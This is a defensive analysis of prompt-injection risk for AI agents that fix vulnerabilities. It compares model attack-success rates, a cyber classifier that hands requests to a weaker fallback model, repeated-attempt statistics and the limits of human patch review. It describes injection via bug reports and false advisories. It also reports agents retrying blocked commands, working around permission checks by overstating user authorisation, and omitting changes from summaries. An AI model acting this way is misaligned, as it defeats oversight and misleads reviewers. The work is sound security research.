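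Models' resistance rankings don't carry over well from one setting to another. Sonnet 5 was the most resistant model against the stronger Shade in coding, but in computer-use tests attacks succeeded against it 2.25% of the time, compared with 0.18% for Opus 5. Turning off extended reasoning roughly doubled Sonnet's failure rate against coding attacks, to 40.30%, but slightly reduced Opus's. A company choosing a model for its triage agent should therefore test it on triage, with the settings it plans to use.

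The strongest argument for training a model to resist injections is that the protection covers whatever the model reads, including sources nobody thought to filter. A trained model can also ignore an injection and still finish its task, whereas a filter may have to reject the whole report.

But the low rates cover only the harms the tests look for. The tests would miss an agent that mislabels a report or installs the version a false advisory recommends, because it hasn't leaked or destroyed anything. Training a model to ignore instructions in data doesn't protect against false claims, although verification prompting might. Such training is also harder to apply to bug reports, because they usually ask for a change.

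### When a safety filter hands the task to a weaker model

Fable 5.1 has a separate classifier meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. In tests with the earlier version of Shade, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the coding requests sent to Fable 5.1 that got a valid response. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 handled and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered.

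The stronger Shade produced the same pattern. About 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was against that model. Fable 5.1 resisted in all 2,826 requests it answered. These results aren't entirely comparable, because the classifier decided which requests each model received, and the ones it let through to Fable 5.1 may have contained milder attacks. On Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, the two models had almost identical attack success rates of 0.06% and 0.07%.

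Vulnerability reports and exploit code are likely to set off a cyber classifier, so a company may choose a model for its resistance to prompt injection and still have a fallback model read its most hostile text. Anthropic writes that it is working on how its classifiers interact, and that Fable 5.1's safeguards allow all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Until this interaction improves, a company should log which model answered each request and test the fallback model as carefully as the main one.

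### Why a low rate per attempt may not be low enough

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single attack succeeded 4.7% of the time in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark.

| Attempts | Predicted if attempts are independent | Measured |
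|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The prediction is close at ten attempts but far too high at 100. Some targets probably fail within a few attempts while others resist nearly all of them, so repeated failures suggest that the next attempt will fail too. Even so, a persistent attacker succeeded more than half the time against a model that stopped 95% of single attacks.

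An attacker can also spread attempts over many projects. On the newer benchmark, attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time. If 1,000 projects ran an agent with that failure rate and each received one malicious issue, the expected number of successes would be one, whether or not the attempts were independent. If they were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. If the issues all had the same wording and the agents were alike, nearly all the attempts might fail, or many might succeed.

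An attack success rate of 0.1% may be acceptable for a single small project, particularly if its agent can only set labels. It is much less acceptable for an agent with publication tokens for a package that millions of people use, because one successful attack could reach all of them.

### Approval requests and the people who answer them

People can review an agent's work before it takes an action, such as running a command, and before someone merges its patch. Approval before an action can prevent harm that a later code review would miss, such as a leaked token. But at the false-alarm rate that Zhao and colleagues measured, a company whose agents make 10,000 harmless tool calls a day would have to answer 100 unnecessary approval requests each day.

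Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve such requests without reading them. Attacks are so rare that a reviewer may see thousands of harmless requests before a malicious one, and learn from each harmless one that approval is safe. Czarniak, a consultant, warns of burnout and alarm fatigue if engineers have to check every finding a model produces, but gives no measurements of how fast reviewers become careless. There also seems to be no published measurement of this for people supervising remediation agents.

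Czarniak would show a person only the findings that the agent has demonstrated with a working test in a sandbox. Like OpenAI's reproduction rule, this would remove many fabricated reports but also discard some real flaws.

AI companies have responded by having other models handle some approvals. Claude Code's default setting, auto mode, combines the injection probes, which check incoming text, with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Checking both is an advantage. In Anthropic's browser tests, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 without these safeguards and none with them. However, these were ready-made attacks developed against an older model, and the agents were browsing rather than repairing code.

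OpenAI's coding agent has a similar feature, Auto-review, in which a second model judges commands that would run outside the sandbox. When OpenAI tested what agents do after a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Anthropic reports rare cases of its model working around broken permission checks during internal use, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In these cases, the agents were trying to finish their tasks and no attacker was involved. A permission system must therefore enforce refusals in ordinary code instead of relying on the agent to respect them.

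OpenAI gives its agents a policy on when to pause for the user's approval. In workplace tests with ambiguous instructions, the policy reduced harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. The policy helps against honest mistakes, but an agent that has accepted an injected instruction as part of its job may not ask for approval.

### Do reviewers catch bad patches?

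Reviewers can't rely heavily on functional tests to judge whether a fix is secure. Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, asked Fable 5 to fix vulnerabilities in real code using Claude Code. The agent's code worked in 59.8% of tasks but was secure in only 19.0%. So at least 40.8% of the tasks ended with code that worked but wasn't secure, even with no attacker involved, and a reviewer who approved every fix that passed the functional tests would have approved all of it.

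There is little direct evidence on how many such patches people catch. The studies of misleading bug reports used scanners and models as reviewers, and no published experiment seems to have had maintainers review the resulting patches without expecting an attack. Claims that human review controls the risk therefore rest mostly on reasoning and individual cases.

Some of those cases are encouraging, such as the Red Hat maintainer who recognised that an SQLite flaw was fabricated. People can also use knowledge that isn't in the code. Czarniak gives the example of a service with a badly configured internal address. An agent may find the bad setting, while a person may ask why the service can read so much of the database. This is the best argument for human review, because a reviewer who knows why a security check exists can reject a politely worded request to remove it, which a filter or a trained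 model would probably let through.

People review changes poorly when the agent controls what they see. In NVIDIA's test, the agent's summary left out the delay it had added to the program, and the user who assigned an issue to Copilot couldn't see the hidden instructions in it. A reviewer should read the changed code and the raw report before the agent's summary. A warning can also narrow attention too much. Czarniak notes that a model given a specific alert may fix the local error and miss a larger problem in the same file, and a hurried person could easily do the same.

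An attack that looks like ordinary work can get past filters, trained resistance and human review. A request to install a plausible package may contain no suspicious wording for a filter to find, nothing obviously harmful for the model to refuse, and nothing unusual for a tired reviewer to notice. Multiplying the three defences' failure rates can therefore underestimate the risk. If a filter, a model and a reviewer each missed 10% of attacks independently, only one attack in 1,000 would succeed, but if all three missed the same attacks, one in ten would.

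### Reviewing patches in an emergency

Careful review also takes time. Czarniak cites a Mandiant figure of minus seven days for the average time from patch to first exploitation, so attackers often exploit a flaw about a week before a fix exists. Faster merging can't prevent those early attacks, but each day of delay leaves the company exposed to attackers who already know how to exploit the flaw.

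Suppose the web shop runs on PHP, a programming language for websites, and PHP's developers release a fix for a critical flaw that attackers may already be using. Waiting a week for a full review would be hard to justify.

This kind of fix also needs less review than a patch that an agent writes. PHP's own developers wrote it, so the shop can confirm that the release is official, run its tests and install it the same day. A person mainly needs to check that the agent changed only the PHP version. If the agent also rewrites some of the shop's code to work with the new version, those changes deserve a separate, slower review.

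A company can also gain time by temporarily restricting access to its site. It loses visitors and sales, but it can delay an unreviewed change without leaving the flaw open to everyone. The extra time helps if the agent relies on outside advice, because false claims about a new flaw are hardest to check in the first hours.

Czarniak also recommends automatic rollback, which returns a system to its last working state when a new change causes trouble. This makes quick merging safer if a patch breaks something visible, but helps much less if a malicious patch works normally, because nothing triggers the rollback. Rollback also can't recover credentials that the patch has already sent out. Rolling back a security update restores the original flaw, so someone has to decide which risk is worse.
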